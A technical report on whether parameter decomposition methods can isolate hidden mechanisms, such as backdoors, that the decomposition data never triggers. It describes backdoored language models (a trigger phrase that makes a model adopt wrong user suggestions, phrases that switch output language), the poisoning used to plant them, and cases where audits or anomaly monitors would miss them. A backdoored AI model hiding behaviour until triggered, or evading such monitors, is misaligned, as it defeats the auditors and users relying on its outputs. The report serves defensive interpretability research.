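# Whether parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that its data never activates

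## Weights, mechanisms and the data used to separate them

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. The methods look for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. The hope is that each piece matches a mechanism, meaning a part of the weights that carries out one step of the network's computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Several of them developed later versions at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

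The number of pieces a network needs depends on the inputs someone supplies. A network may contain a mechanism that none of those inputs triggers, such as a hidden rule to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Auditors looking for hidden behaviour would like to know whether parameter decomposition can find such a mechanism.

### Basic terms

A network's weights are numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A layer typically stores its weights in a matrix W and multiplies the incoming activations x by it. For example, if W doubles the first number and replaces the second with zero, x = (3, 5) becomes (6, 0). The layer then usually applies a nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it works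 as a gate.

The simplest building block is a rank-one matrix, the product u vᵀ of two vectors. It multiplies u by the dot product of v and the input. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (5, 7) gives (0, 15), and the input (0, 7) gives (0, 0). Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. The smallest number of rank-one matrices needed is the matrix's rank, which never exceeds its number of rows or columns.

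A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", often as a direction in activation space. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built the standard small example in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one version, the network compresses five input numbers, most of them zero at any time, into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct all five as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training tends to arrange the five columns of W as the corners of a regular pentagon.

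Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they interfere. If each column has length one and only feature 1 is on, the five readings before the bias b are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A slightly negative bias followed by the ReLU sets all but the first to zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition for the same toy model: the vectors for represented features can avoid overlap only if they don't outnumber the hidden dimensions.

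Ablation means scaling a piece of the network down, partly or to zero, and checking whether the output changes. Braun and colleagues illustrate it with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in the space of all weights holds this fact, even if that vector involves many neurons in several layers. Ablating it should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

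### Why look in the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a worked example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. A small language model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of a fraction of the training examples and changes their target answers to match the user's suggestion, so the model learns to agree with the user when the phrase is present. The trained model gets about 88% of questions right without the phrase but follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time when the phrase is added.

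A tester would have to guess the phrase that the model was trained to react to. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model takes as input), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion possible four-token phrases. The tester also does not know that the length is four. But training changed some of the model's weights to produce the reaction, and those changes are in the model's file whether or not anyone ever types the phrase.

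Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, note that backdoors by definition fall outside ordinary data, and that developers who release a model's weights often keep its training data private. An auditor therefore cannot simply replay the examples that installed the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan instead compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from, which is a separate approach from parameter decomposition.

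Having the weights does not guarantee that a hidden mechanism can be found. Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect by examining them. Those results cover particular kinds of network, and an attacker who must install the backdoor through ordinary training may have less freedom.

### Two approaches before 2025

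The obvious way to split a matrix W is singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data. SVD writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by how strongly W stretches its input along each one's reading direction. The reading directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. Researchers applied SVD to trained networks in 2022 and 2023 and found interpretable structure, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge.

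But SVD yields no more parts than the matrix's rank. In the pentagon example, W has five columns, each with a separate function, but only rank two, so SVD returns two parts that each blend several features. The pentagon is regular, so W stretches equally in every direction of the plane. The two singular values are therefore equal, and any rotation of the two parts is equally valid. SVD also handles one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers.

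The approach is still used because it takes little compute. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it, without data or training, to attention weights in CLIP, a model that links images to text. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, does something similar for the feed-forward layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its parts are also orthogonal, so the same limit on their number applies.

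Sparse dictionaries avoid that limit by working on activations. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns a set of directions, often far more than there are dimensions, and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. This suits superposition well, but the directions are learned from activations on a particular dataset. Zhong and Raghunathan state that there is no backdoor feature unless backdoor activations make up a sizable share of that dataset.

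A later experiment suggests that this is a little too strong. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a set of English-French language models with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase does the same for German. They trained some sparse autoencoders on data without trigger phrases. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, these autoencoders still contained features that distinguished triggered prompts from others fairly well. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Amplifying one feature made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time.

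The likely reason is that the backdoor uses mechanisms the model already has. Ordinary French text activates the mechanisms for writing French, so a dictionary can learn them without seeing the trigger. But that text doesn't activate the link from the Latin phrase to those mechanisms. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the dictionaries that steered best, triggered prompts switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German, so those dictionaries had lost the link. A dictionary can therefore capture a backdoor's effect but miss the condition that triggers it. The researchers also used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features, which an auditor who doesn't know the phrase could not do.

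### What parameter decomposition asks for

Parameter decomposition goes back to the weights but drops the cap on the number of parts. Braun and colleagues set three requirements for these parts, which are called parameter components. They must sum to the weights of the target network, the network under study (faithfulness). As few of them as possible should be necessary on any input (minimality). Each should involve few layers and few ranks (simplicity).

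As worded, only minimality depends on data. One can check a sum or count the ranks in a matrix without running the network, but finding how many components an input needs requires the input. Braun and colleagues define minimality over the network's training distribution, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines it over each datapoint in the training dataset. If that meant all the data that trained the target network, including poisoned examples, it would include the trigger for a deliberately trained backdoor. An auditor usually has to use other inputs. In this report, the decomposition dataset is whatever set of inputs the auditor uses.

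The pentagon shows why the method needs data. W can be split into five matrices, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere, or into the two matrices given by SVD. Both sets sum exactly to W and contain only rank-one matrices, so faithfulness and rank do not distinguish them. Inputs do, because when a single feature is on, one of the five column matrices is enough, whereas the SVD split usually needs both of its matrices.

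The published methods also depend on data in other ways. The 2025 attribution-based method penalises complexity only in components that are active on the current input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on how often each component is used and a fourth requirement, that the output should survive any combination of ablations among the components an input does not need. Both are computed on data. The only constraints that hold without any input are the requirement that the components sum to the network's weights and, in the versions that build everything from rank-one pieces, the limit on rank.

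### Three meanings of "recover"

Suppose feature 5 of the pentagon never occurs in the decomposition dataset. The fifth column of W is then a dormant mechanism, meaning it is in the weights but doesn't affect the output on any input in the dataset. Whether a decomposition recovers it depends on how "recover" is defined.

In the weakest sense, a decomposition finds the column if the column is present in the sum of its components. Faithfulness guarantees this, because the components must add up to W. But this test is almost useless, because the undivided matrix also passes it.

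A more useful requirement is that the column have its own component, or its own cluster of components, with nothing else mixed in. An auditor could then delete the mechanism without changing the rest of the network.

An auditor most wants the part to be legible, so that an analyst could tell what activates it and what it does. Researchers commonly work this out by collecting inputs on which a component is active and looking for what they have in common, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in the 2026 paper. A dormant mechanism has no such inputs in the data, so the analyst would have to interpret its reading and writing directions directly or construct new inputs to try.

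An analysis of weights can reveal a clue to a backdoor's trigger without isolating the mechanism behind it. Khilar computes a statistic on weight changes that ranks "ledger" as the top trigger candidate among all 49,152 tokens. Yet restoring every weight the statistic examined to its original value left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts.

Braun and colleagues found that components often "die" in training, meaning that no input in the dataset activates them. In one experiment, they supplied 130 components for a network that computes 100 functions. If a dormant mechanism did end up in its own component, that component would also be inactive on the whole dataset, so its activity could not distinguish it from spare capacity.

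### Three ways of being absent

A mechanism can be dormant because its input direction, v, never occurs in the dataset. The dot product of v with every activation vector in the dataset is then zero, so the mechanism's output is zero too. Braun and colleagues note in passing that learned components will ignore directions along which there are no activations.

A mechanism can also stay inactive because a ReLU outputs zero, even though its inputs occur in the data. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(q + l − 1.5), where q is 1 if the text contains "quartz" and l is 1 if it contains "ledger", and both are otherwise 0. A dataset with some geology texts and some bookkeeping texts can activate both input directions, but either word alone brings the sum to only −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero unless both words appear in the same text. Bushnaq and colleagues give both the unread direction and the inactive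 ReLU as ordinary reasons why some of a network's weights are unused on a given input. For a dormant mechanism, one or the other holds on every input in the dataset.

Ablation can have different effects in the two cases. If only a negative weight keeps a gate closed, removing that weight may open the gate and change the output. The dataset then provides some evidence about a mechanism that the intact network never uses on it. If the inputs have no component along the direction a mechanism reads, scaling the mechanism up or down doesn't change the output.

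Superposition blurs the distinction between a missing direction and a closed gate, because the absence of one feature can produce both. When feature 5 is absent from the pentagon network's data, the first matrix never receives the input that its fifth column multiplies, so that layer has a missing direction. The fifth row of the second matrix still produces nonzero values, because it corresponds to a direction in the hidden plane that overlaps with the other four features. The bias and the ReLU then remove those values, so the gate is closed in that layer.

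In the remaining case, the trigger occurs in the kind of data the auditor uses, but so rarely that a sample can miss it. If it appears in a fraction p of inputs and the auditor draws N of them independently, the chance of missing it is about e^(−pN). For a trigger that appears once in a million inputs, a sample of 100,000 misses it 90% of the time and a sample of three million about 5% of the time. Drawing more data of the same kind therefore helps, unlike in the case where such data never contains the trigger phrase.

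Even a trigger that appears in the data may be too rare to learn from reliably. Antoun and colleagues compared dictionaries for the middle layer of the larger Gaperon model, trained with triggers in either about 0.02% or about 1% of the data. At the lower rate, the best run separated French-triggered prompts with an F1 of 0.95, but the median run's F1 was only 0.32. At the higher rate, both were 1.00.

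## Attribution-based decomposition and its description-length argument (January 2025)

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first parameter decomposition method, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ*. Braun and colleagues look for C parameter components, P₁ to P_C, which are vectors of the same length that add up to θ*. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts the components to reduce three losses, which measure how far the components fall short of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The method is named for its use of attributions to estimate which components an input needs.

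### The three losses

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components, averaged over all the weights. It involves no inputs.

The minimality loss takes two passes through the network. In the first, the method runs the target network on an input x and estimates how much each component affects the output. It does this with gradients, which give the rate at which each output changes as each weight changes. If one multiplies each weight's gradient by the component's value for that weight and adds up the products, the result estimates how much the output would change without the component. The attribution A combines these estimates over the network's d outputs:

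A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) · P_c,i )² ]

Here f_o is the o-th output, and i runs over the weights. In a single-matrix network, a component might read the direction (1, 0) and write (0, 3). On the input (5, 7), it contributes (0, 15) to the output, so its attribution is √(15²/2), or about 10.6. On (0, 7), it contributes nothing, so its attribution is zero.

The estimate is exact for a single matrix, but a ReLU can make it badly wrong. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − 2b) with a = b = 1. The sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to its weights make no difference. The gradients are therefore zero, and so is the attribution of a component that holds the weight −2. But removing that component would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 1. Ablation can sometimes reveal a dormant mechanism by activating an inactive neuron in this way, and gradient attributions miss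 that evidence.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that gradients only approximate the effect of ablation. They give the example of softmax, the function that turns an attention layer's scores into proportions. When one score dominates, the softmax saturates and barely responds to small changes. In the comments on *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, the LessWrong post that announced the method, one of the developers reports that they also tried ablating components one at a time and didn't notice much difference. They had tried this mostly on one small hand-built network.

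In the second pass, the method selects the components with the largest attributions and runs the network with their sum as its weights. The minimality loss is the distance between the resulting output and the target network's output. The method selects components across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more components than a simple one. With 2,048 inputs in a batch and an average of 1.28 components per input, it keeps the 2,621 largest attributions. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compare activations inside the network, because the selected components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

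The simplicity loss is a stand-in for rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which gradient descent can't reduce directly because a count changes in jumps. The method instead raises each singular value to a power p, no greater than 1, and adds the results, which is a version of the Schatten norm. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 4 and 0 scores 2, while a matrix with singular values 2 and 2 scores about 2.8, so the lower-rank matrix has the lower loss. The penalty covers only the components that the method selected for the current input.

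### Ablation in any combination

A few components may reproduce a network's output through a mechanism the network doesn't use. For example, a target network might have two neurons, A and B, and four weights, one into and one out of each neuron. With weights (1, 1, 0, 0), it uses only neuron A and outputs x for any positive x. Two components that sum exactly to these weights are P₁ = (0, 0, 1, 1), which does the same job with neuron B, and P₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1). P₁ alone gives the right output for every input, even though the target network doesn't use neuron B.

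Braun and colleagues describe a general version of this trick, in which the last component is θ* minus the sum of the others. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, a 2025 LessWrong explainer, calls such components "filler".

To rule this out, Braun and colleagues define inactivity strictly. If a set of components is inactive on an input, scaling them down, partly or completely and in any combination, should not change the output. The two-neuron decomposition fails this test because keeping P₁ whole and shrinking P₂ by half changes the weights to (½, ½, ½, ½), and the network then outputs x/2 instead of x.

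Checking every combination is infeasible, because 100 inactive components have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations even if each is only switched fully on or off. The method therefore uses attributions as a rough test. They do detect the fault in the two-neuron example, because P₁ contains only weights that the target network doesn't use. Its attribution is zero, so the method wouldn't select it ahead of P₂.

The strict definition is less helpful for a dormant mechanism whose input direction never occurs in the decomposition dataset. Scaling the mechanism never changes an output on that data, so it passes the test however the decomposition divides it.

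### Counting bits

Braun and colleagues justify the minimality and simplicity losses with the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest. They count the bits needed to state which components the network uses on an input and how strongly it uses them.

Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix in one layer, and that encoding one attribution takes α bits. A dense code lists the attributions of all C components in order, which takes Cα bits. A sparse code lists only the nonzero attributions, each with the index of its component. An index takes log₂ C bits, so the sparse code uses α + log₂ C bits per active component.

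With C = 1,024 and α = 8, the dense code always uses 8,192 bits. The sparse code uses 10 + 8 = 18 bits per active component, or 180 bits for an input that activates ten. The sparse code is shorter when at most 455 components are active.

Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one matrix. If two rank-one parts always work together, naming them separately wastes bits. A merged component takes 26 bits (10 for one name and 16 for two attributions), while two separate components take 36. But the merged component also takes 26 bits on inputs that need only one of its parts.

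| Parts the input needs | Cost as two components | Cost as one merged component |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 bits | 26 bits |
| Only one | 18 bits | 26 bits |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Merging saves 10 bits when an input needs both parts and wastes 8 when it needs only one. It therefore shortens the description on average if more than 8/18 (about 44%) of the inputs that need either part need both. In general, the threshold is α / (α + log₂ C). The threshold rises with α, and in the limit of large α all components stay rank one. With α = 0, everything merges and the decomposition returns the original network.

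For components of any rank, the total for an input x is:

L(x) = Σ_c [A_c(x) ≠ 0] · ( log₂ C + α · rank(P_c) )

The square bracket equals 1 if the component is active on x and 0 otherwise, and rank(P_c) is the sum of the component's ranks over all layers. The first term counts the active components and the second adds up their ranks, which the minimality and simplicity losses approximate, respectively. In training, Braun and colleagues choose the weight on each loss freely, so log₂ C and α don't fix the balance between the two losses.

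A commenter on the announcement post questioned the second term, asking why a rank-two component should need two numbers when the method computes one attribution for the whole component. But if every component needed only one number, a merged pair would take 18 bits whether the input needed one part or both, and merging would never take more bits than keeping the parts separate. The bit count would then favour leaving the network in one piece.

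The developer who replied said the idea was to encode each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. If one person sends another a description of what the network did, it isn't obvious why the recipient would want the extra numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more practical reason in their 2026 paper, which uses a similar formula to group rank-one pieces into larger components. There, the rank term represents how much of the weights a person must inspect to understand one output.

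### Why a dead component costs nothing

The formula sums over the components that are active on x, and the method averages this sum over the decomposition dataset. A component that is never active therefore adds zero bits, whatever its rank and however many dormant mechanisms it contains. Only the last row of the table applies to two dormant parts, and it gives no reason to merge them or to keep them apart.

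Nearly the same is true of rarely used components. If two rank-one mechanisms each operate on one input in a million, and never on the same one, keeping them separate instead of merging them saves an average of 0.000016 bits per input.

During training, the minimality loss is computed by running the network with only the selected components, and the simplicity loss penalises only those components, so faithfulness is the only loss that affects a component the method never selects. Faithfulness depends only on the sum of the components. If that sum is 0.3 too low at some weight, raising any one component by 0.3 at that weight corrects the error equally well.

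The bit count gives some reason to keep dormant weights out of active components. Adding a dormant rank-one part to an active component can raise that component's rank by one, which adds 8 bits to the description length each time the component is active. Moving the part to a dead component avoids those extra bits. This advantage disappears if the dormant part can be spread over active components without raising their rank. The bit count also gives no reason to separate dormant mechanisms from one another once they are in dead components.

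Braun and colleagues nearly make this point when they discuss their first toy network. The gradient for a weight matrix combines the activations that enter the matrix with the gradients that come back from the output, so a component has a large attribution only if it reads directions that have activations and writes directions that affect the output. They therefore remark that learned components will ignore directions without activations, as well as directions with no effect downstream. These correspond to the two main ways a mechanism can be dormant, the missing input direction and the closed gate. But the remark can't apply to all the components together, because if the target network has weights along an unused direction, faithfulness requires some component to contain them.

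A fuller version of the description-length principle would also count the length of describing dead components. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out the standard two-part code, which adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data encoded using it. Here the hypothesis would be the list of components. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which Sharkey, one of the method's developers, wrote with Ayonrinde and Pearce, comes closer to this for sparse autoencoders. It treats an explanation of a network's activations as including both the codes for individual inputs and the decoder that turns those codes back into activations. The attribution-based count includes only the per-input part.

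Penalizing the components' description length would not necessarily isolate dormant mechanisms. Suppose that three of the pentagon network's five features never occur. The network's first matrix has two rows and five columns, so a rank-one piece takes 2 + 5 = 7 numbers to describe, or 56 bits at 8 bits per number. Describing the three dormant columns as three separate pieces would take 168 bits. But together the columns have rank two, so two pieces that mix columns can describe them in 112 bits. The shorter description therefore fails to separate the three mechanisms.

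A code that uses no bits for zeros reverses the result. Each dormant column then needs only its two values and a label identifying the column. That takes about 18 bits per column and 55 bits for all three, while the two blends need at least 80. A two-part code would therefore give some arrangements of the dormant weights shorter descriptions than others, but the differences would reflect assumptions about what weights usually look like rather than evidence about what these weights do.

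### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. Two were superposition networks. One, the pentagon, had five features in two dimensions, and the other was a larger version with 40 features in ten. For both, the correct decomposition had one component for each column of the weight matrix.

Braun and colleagues measured the match in two ways. For each column, they found the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions match exactly. The cosine averaged 0.998 for the small network and 0.996 for the large one. They then divided the length of the component's column by the length of the true one. This ratio averaged 0.893 for the small network and 0.935 for the large one, so the components' columns were on average 11% and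 7% too short. Since the components still summed to the target weights, the missing part of each column had to be in other components. They suspect that each component had picked up small amounts of other mechanisms.

The small network was also hard to decompose. The method worked on it only when attributions came from the components' own network instead of the target network, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

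The next network had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues supplied 130 components and found one for each of the 100 functions. Each of these used largely the same neurons as the target network did for that function. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the split of one of the two weight matrices was wrong. As a partial check of the "any combination" condition, Braun and colleagues ablated random halves of the components. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but a lot if they were ablated. Some components also contained part of a second function, and ablating one of these caused large errors when the second function was in use.

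The number of components selected per input affected this mixing. On average, one of the 100 input features was active at a time. When the method selected 1.28 components per input, more than it needed, it split some functions across several components. When it selected exactly one, more components contained two whole functions. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer largely removed both problems. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, for a real network, one would not usually know in advance the right number of components to select.

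Later work has changed what this experiment is evidence for. Braun and colleagues described the network as computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish whether it was the same as computation in superposition, which depends on most inputs being zero at any time. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's good performance to an unintended feature of its design. Its inputs also reach the output by a path that bypasses the neurons, and the random vectors that encode them overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The network gained its advantage by dealing with this leak. Without the leak, it did no better than a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

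The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate functions that share neurons, but not that it can do so when a network actually computes more functions than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, have since trained a network that appears to do this. They removed the bypass and penalised the fourth power of the error instead of the square, so that ignoring any function completely greatly increases the loss. Each function in their network uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributes to ten to twelve functions. They intend to use the network to test parameter decomposition.

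A third kind of network spread the same 100 functions over two layers of 25 neurons each. Braun and colleagues used 200 components and again found components for individual functions, some of which spanned both layers. More components contained two functions than in the one-layer case.

The appendix to their paper describes a hand-built network that resembles a backdoor more closely than the others. It has one ordinary input and four control bits, each usually 0. When a control bit is set to 1, the network adds a particular curve to its output, using ten neurons reserved for that curve. In the best of many runs, the method approximately separated the four curves, but some weights ended up in the wrong component.

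None of these experiments included a dormant mechanism. Braun and colleagues decomposed the superposition networks on the same input distribution they were trained on, and in every experiment each feature or control bit had a fixed chance of appearing in each input. Multiplying that chance by the number of inputs used to train the decomposition gives the expected number of times each mechanism was active.

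| Network | Mechanisms | Chance of each per input | Appearances of each in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 5 | 5% | about 2 million |
| Superposition, 40 features | 40 | 5% | about 2 million |
| One layer, 50 neurons | 100 | 1% | about 800,000 |
| Two layers, 25 neurons each | 100 | 1% | about 200,000 |
| Hand-built, 4 control bits | 4 | 5% | about 100 million |

The results show that, after a good deal of tuning, the method can often separate mechanisms that the data activated hundreds of thousands of times. Holding one control bit at 0 throughout the decomposition would have kept that bit's curve dormant, which would have tested whether the method can find a known mechanism that the data never activates.

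### Unseen behaviour

Braun and colleagues hoped that parameter decomposition would help with mechanistic anomaly detection. This involves monitoring which mechanisms a network uses on trusted inputs and raising an alarm when it produces an output in some other way. A reader of the announcement post thought the method looked well suited to this, and one of the developers agreed and said they would be excited to see someone try it.

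A monitor of this kind needs less from the decomposition than an auditor does. It can work without isolating or explaining the backdoor, as long as the backdoor's weights are in components that stay inactive on trusted inputs, so that one of them becomes active when the trigger arrives. A single dead component that held every dormant mechanism in the network could raise an alarm, although it wouldn't show which mechanism was responsible. If the decomposition spread the backdoor over components that are always active, the set of active components might look normal even when the trigger arrived. The monitor also can't detect the backdoor until someone uses the trigger, which is later than an auditor would want to find it.

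*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists as an open question how well the components explain a network's behaviour on inputs far from its training data. It gives the use of rank-one pieces as one reason for optimism. A rank-one piece can write in only one direction, whatever the input, so a complete list of pieces strictly limits what a layer can do, even on inputs that nobody has tried. But the pieces sum to the original matrix, and together they can write in every direction that the matrix can, so an auditor could get the same overall limit from the matrix without decomposing it.

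## What the objective leaves undetermined when an input never occurs

A decomposition can spread a dormant mechanism over active components without raising their rank. A layer with three input features and two outputs is enough to show how. The examples in this section are hand calculations, not experiments, based on the losses that Braun and colleagues published.

### One withheld feature

Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of three features. The columns of W are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1), the output vectors for features 1, 2 and 3. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that w₁e₁ᵀ is the matrix with w₁ in its first column and zeros elsewhere. The decomposition dataset contains features 1 and 2 but never feature 3.

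Decomposition A has one part for each column: w₁e₁ᵀ, w₂e₂ᵀ and w₃e₃ᵀ. Decomposition B has two parts, w₁(e₁ + e₃)ᵀ and w₂(e₂ + e₃)ᵀ. In B, feature 3 activates both parts, whose outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to the correct output, (1, 1). In both decompositions, every part has rank one and the parts sum exactly to W.

Feature 3 is always zero in the data, so reading e₁ + e₃ gives the same number as reading e₁. Each part of B therefore writes the same thing as the matching part of A. A and B have the same outputs and attributions on every input in the dataset, and ablating any part that is active on an input has the same effect in both.

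| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sum and W | 0 | 0 |
| Parts needed when feature 1 is on | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of each part | 1 | 1 |
| Singular value of each active part | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Separate part for feature 3 | Yes | No |

The last row would matter a lot to an auditor. With A, deleting w₃e₃ᵀ removes mechanism 3 and leaves features 1 and 2 intact, whereas with B, deleting either part breaks a feature the network needs. If feature 3 occurred after deployment, a monitor could notice it with A but not with B, where feature 3 would activate the same two parts as features 1 and 2 occurring together.

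A and B belong to a continuous family. The active parts can be w₁(e₁ + a e₃)ᵀ and w₂(e₂ + b e₃)ᵀ for any numbers a and b, which leaves (1 − a, 1 − b)e₃ᵀ for a dead component. Setting a = b = 0 gives A, and a = b = 1 gives B. With a = 1 and b = 0, the dead component is (0, 1)e₃ᵀ. It writes (0, 1) where the network writes (1, 1), even though it looks like a cleanly isolated mechanism because it has rank one and reads only feature 3.

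B is possible because w₃ is a combination of w₁ and w₂. If w₃ pointed partly in a direction that no active part writes, at least that portion would have to go into a dead component. Superposition makes it less likely that w₃ has such a direction, because the layer has too few independent directions.

In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe idealised conditions under which the decomposition they want should be the global optimum of the stochastic method. There must be no noise between batches and no rounding error, and inactive mechanisms must have no effect on the output. This example can satisfy all three conditions. A is then a global optimum, and so is B, because it has the same loss.

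### Two withheld features

Now add a fourth feature that writes w₄ = (1, −1), and withhold both feature 3 and feature 4. Suppose that the active parts are clean, so that they are exactly w₁e₁ᵀ and w₂e₂ᵀ. Subtracting them from W leaves the remainder R, meaning the target weights minus every component that is active somewhere in the dataset:

R = w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ

But the same matrix can also be written as:

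R = (1, 0)(e₃ + e₄)ᵀ + (0, 1)(e₃ − e₄)ᵀ

We can check this by turning on one feature at a time. With feature 3 alone, the two new parts write (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to w₃. With feature 4 alone, they write (1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to w₄. Neither part corresponds to one of the network's mechanisms. Deleting the part that reads e₃ + e₄ would leave feature 3 writing (0, 1) and feature 4 writing (0, −1), so it would damage both mechanisms without removing either.

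The same freedom exists for any number k of dormant rank-one parts. Put their writing directions in the columns of a matrix U and their reading directions in the columns of V, so that R = UVᵀ. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M,

R = (UM)(VM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The M and its inverse cancel, so the sum doesn't change, but the columns of UM and VM⁻ᵀ define k different rank-one parts. With k = 1, M is a single number that lengthens one vector and shortens the other, and the part stays the same. With more parts, M has k² entries, of which k only rescale vectors in this way. That leaves k² − k numbers that nothing in the data fixes: 2 for two dormant mechanisms, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred.

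The objective also leaves the split of an active mechanism undetermined when the network always uses its pieces together. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a version of the pentagon network with a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle. The stochastic method split that matrix into two rank-one pieces that sum to the identity but follow no particular axes. This does little harm because both pieces belong to one mechanism and an analyst can add them back together, whereas adding dead components only gives R again.

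In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran an experiment on the same network that closely resembles these calculations. They applied the original stochastic algorithm to data in which only feature 2 of the five ever appeared. In the network's first matrix, the active component correctly reproduced the column for feature 2, but its entries for the other four features took arbitrary values, as a and b can in the first example. The decomposition also produced many dead components, with nonzero weights for all the withheld features.

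Vigouroux and Sharkey call the solution on narrow data "underdetermined". Their evidence is a plot of the weights from one very small network, but the plot shows both problems in an actual run, with some dormant weights in the active component and several features mixed in the dead components.

In one experiment, a 12-block language model was decomposed using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The components reproduced the model's output on those prompts, but removing any of them greatly changed its output on ordinary text. This would be expected if active components included weights that the two prompts don't use. It could also happen if the method had merged several general-purpose mechanisms that both prompts use.

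### What an auditor can still read

Mixing the dormant parts doesn't change their sum, R. Each new writing direction is a combination of the old ones, so together they span the same space, and the same is true of the reading directions. If the active parts are clean, an auditor can therefore find which directions the dormant mechanisms, as a group, read from and write to.

How much we learn from this depends on the size of the layer. In the example with four features, the dormant mechanisms read combinations of features 3 and 4 and write to the whole two-dimensional output, so we learn nothing from knowing which space they write to. In a layer with 768 dimensions, finding that all the dormant mechanisms write within a three-dimensional space would narrow the search considerably.

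A single dormant mechanism can be recovered completely if the active parts are clean. When only feature 3 is missing, R = w₃e₃ᵀ, which has rank one and so determines both the input and output directions. The auditor has to add up all the dead components first, because they can partly cancel. For example, if w₃ = (1, 1), the components (5, 0)e₃ᵀ and (−4, 1)e₃ᵀ sum to w₃e₃ᵀ, but neither has w₃ as its output direction.

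This reading can still hold when the active parts have small errors, such as the shrinkage in the attribution-based experiments. If the active parts in the example are 10% too short and dead components hold the missing weights, R has singular values of about 1.42 and 0.10. Its larger rank-one piece writes in exactly the right direction and reads a direction about 4 degrees from feature 3.

Correlated data can cause a more serious error. Suppose that features 1 and 2 always occur together at equal strength. The single part ½(1, 1)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ then gives the same output as two separate parts, so minimality favours merging them. Subtracting this part from the columns for features 1 and 2 leaves ½(1, −1)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ. This remainder has rank one and never affects the output on the dataset, because it depends only on the difference between the two features, which is always zero. It is a by-product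 of merging two ordinary mechanisms, but an auditor might mistake it for a hidden one.

Vigouroux and Sharkey report merging of this kind in a language model. It can occur when two subcomponents (rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix) are always active together and the values they read from the input stay constant. Their decomposition targeting the numpy and pandas prompts in a four-block model found 77 active subcomponents, while the same prompts activated 1,708 in a decomposition of that model on its full data. A rank-one remainder is therefore good evidence of a single dormant mechanism only if the dataset varies the other features independently.

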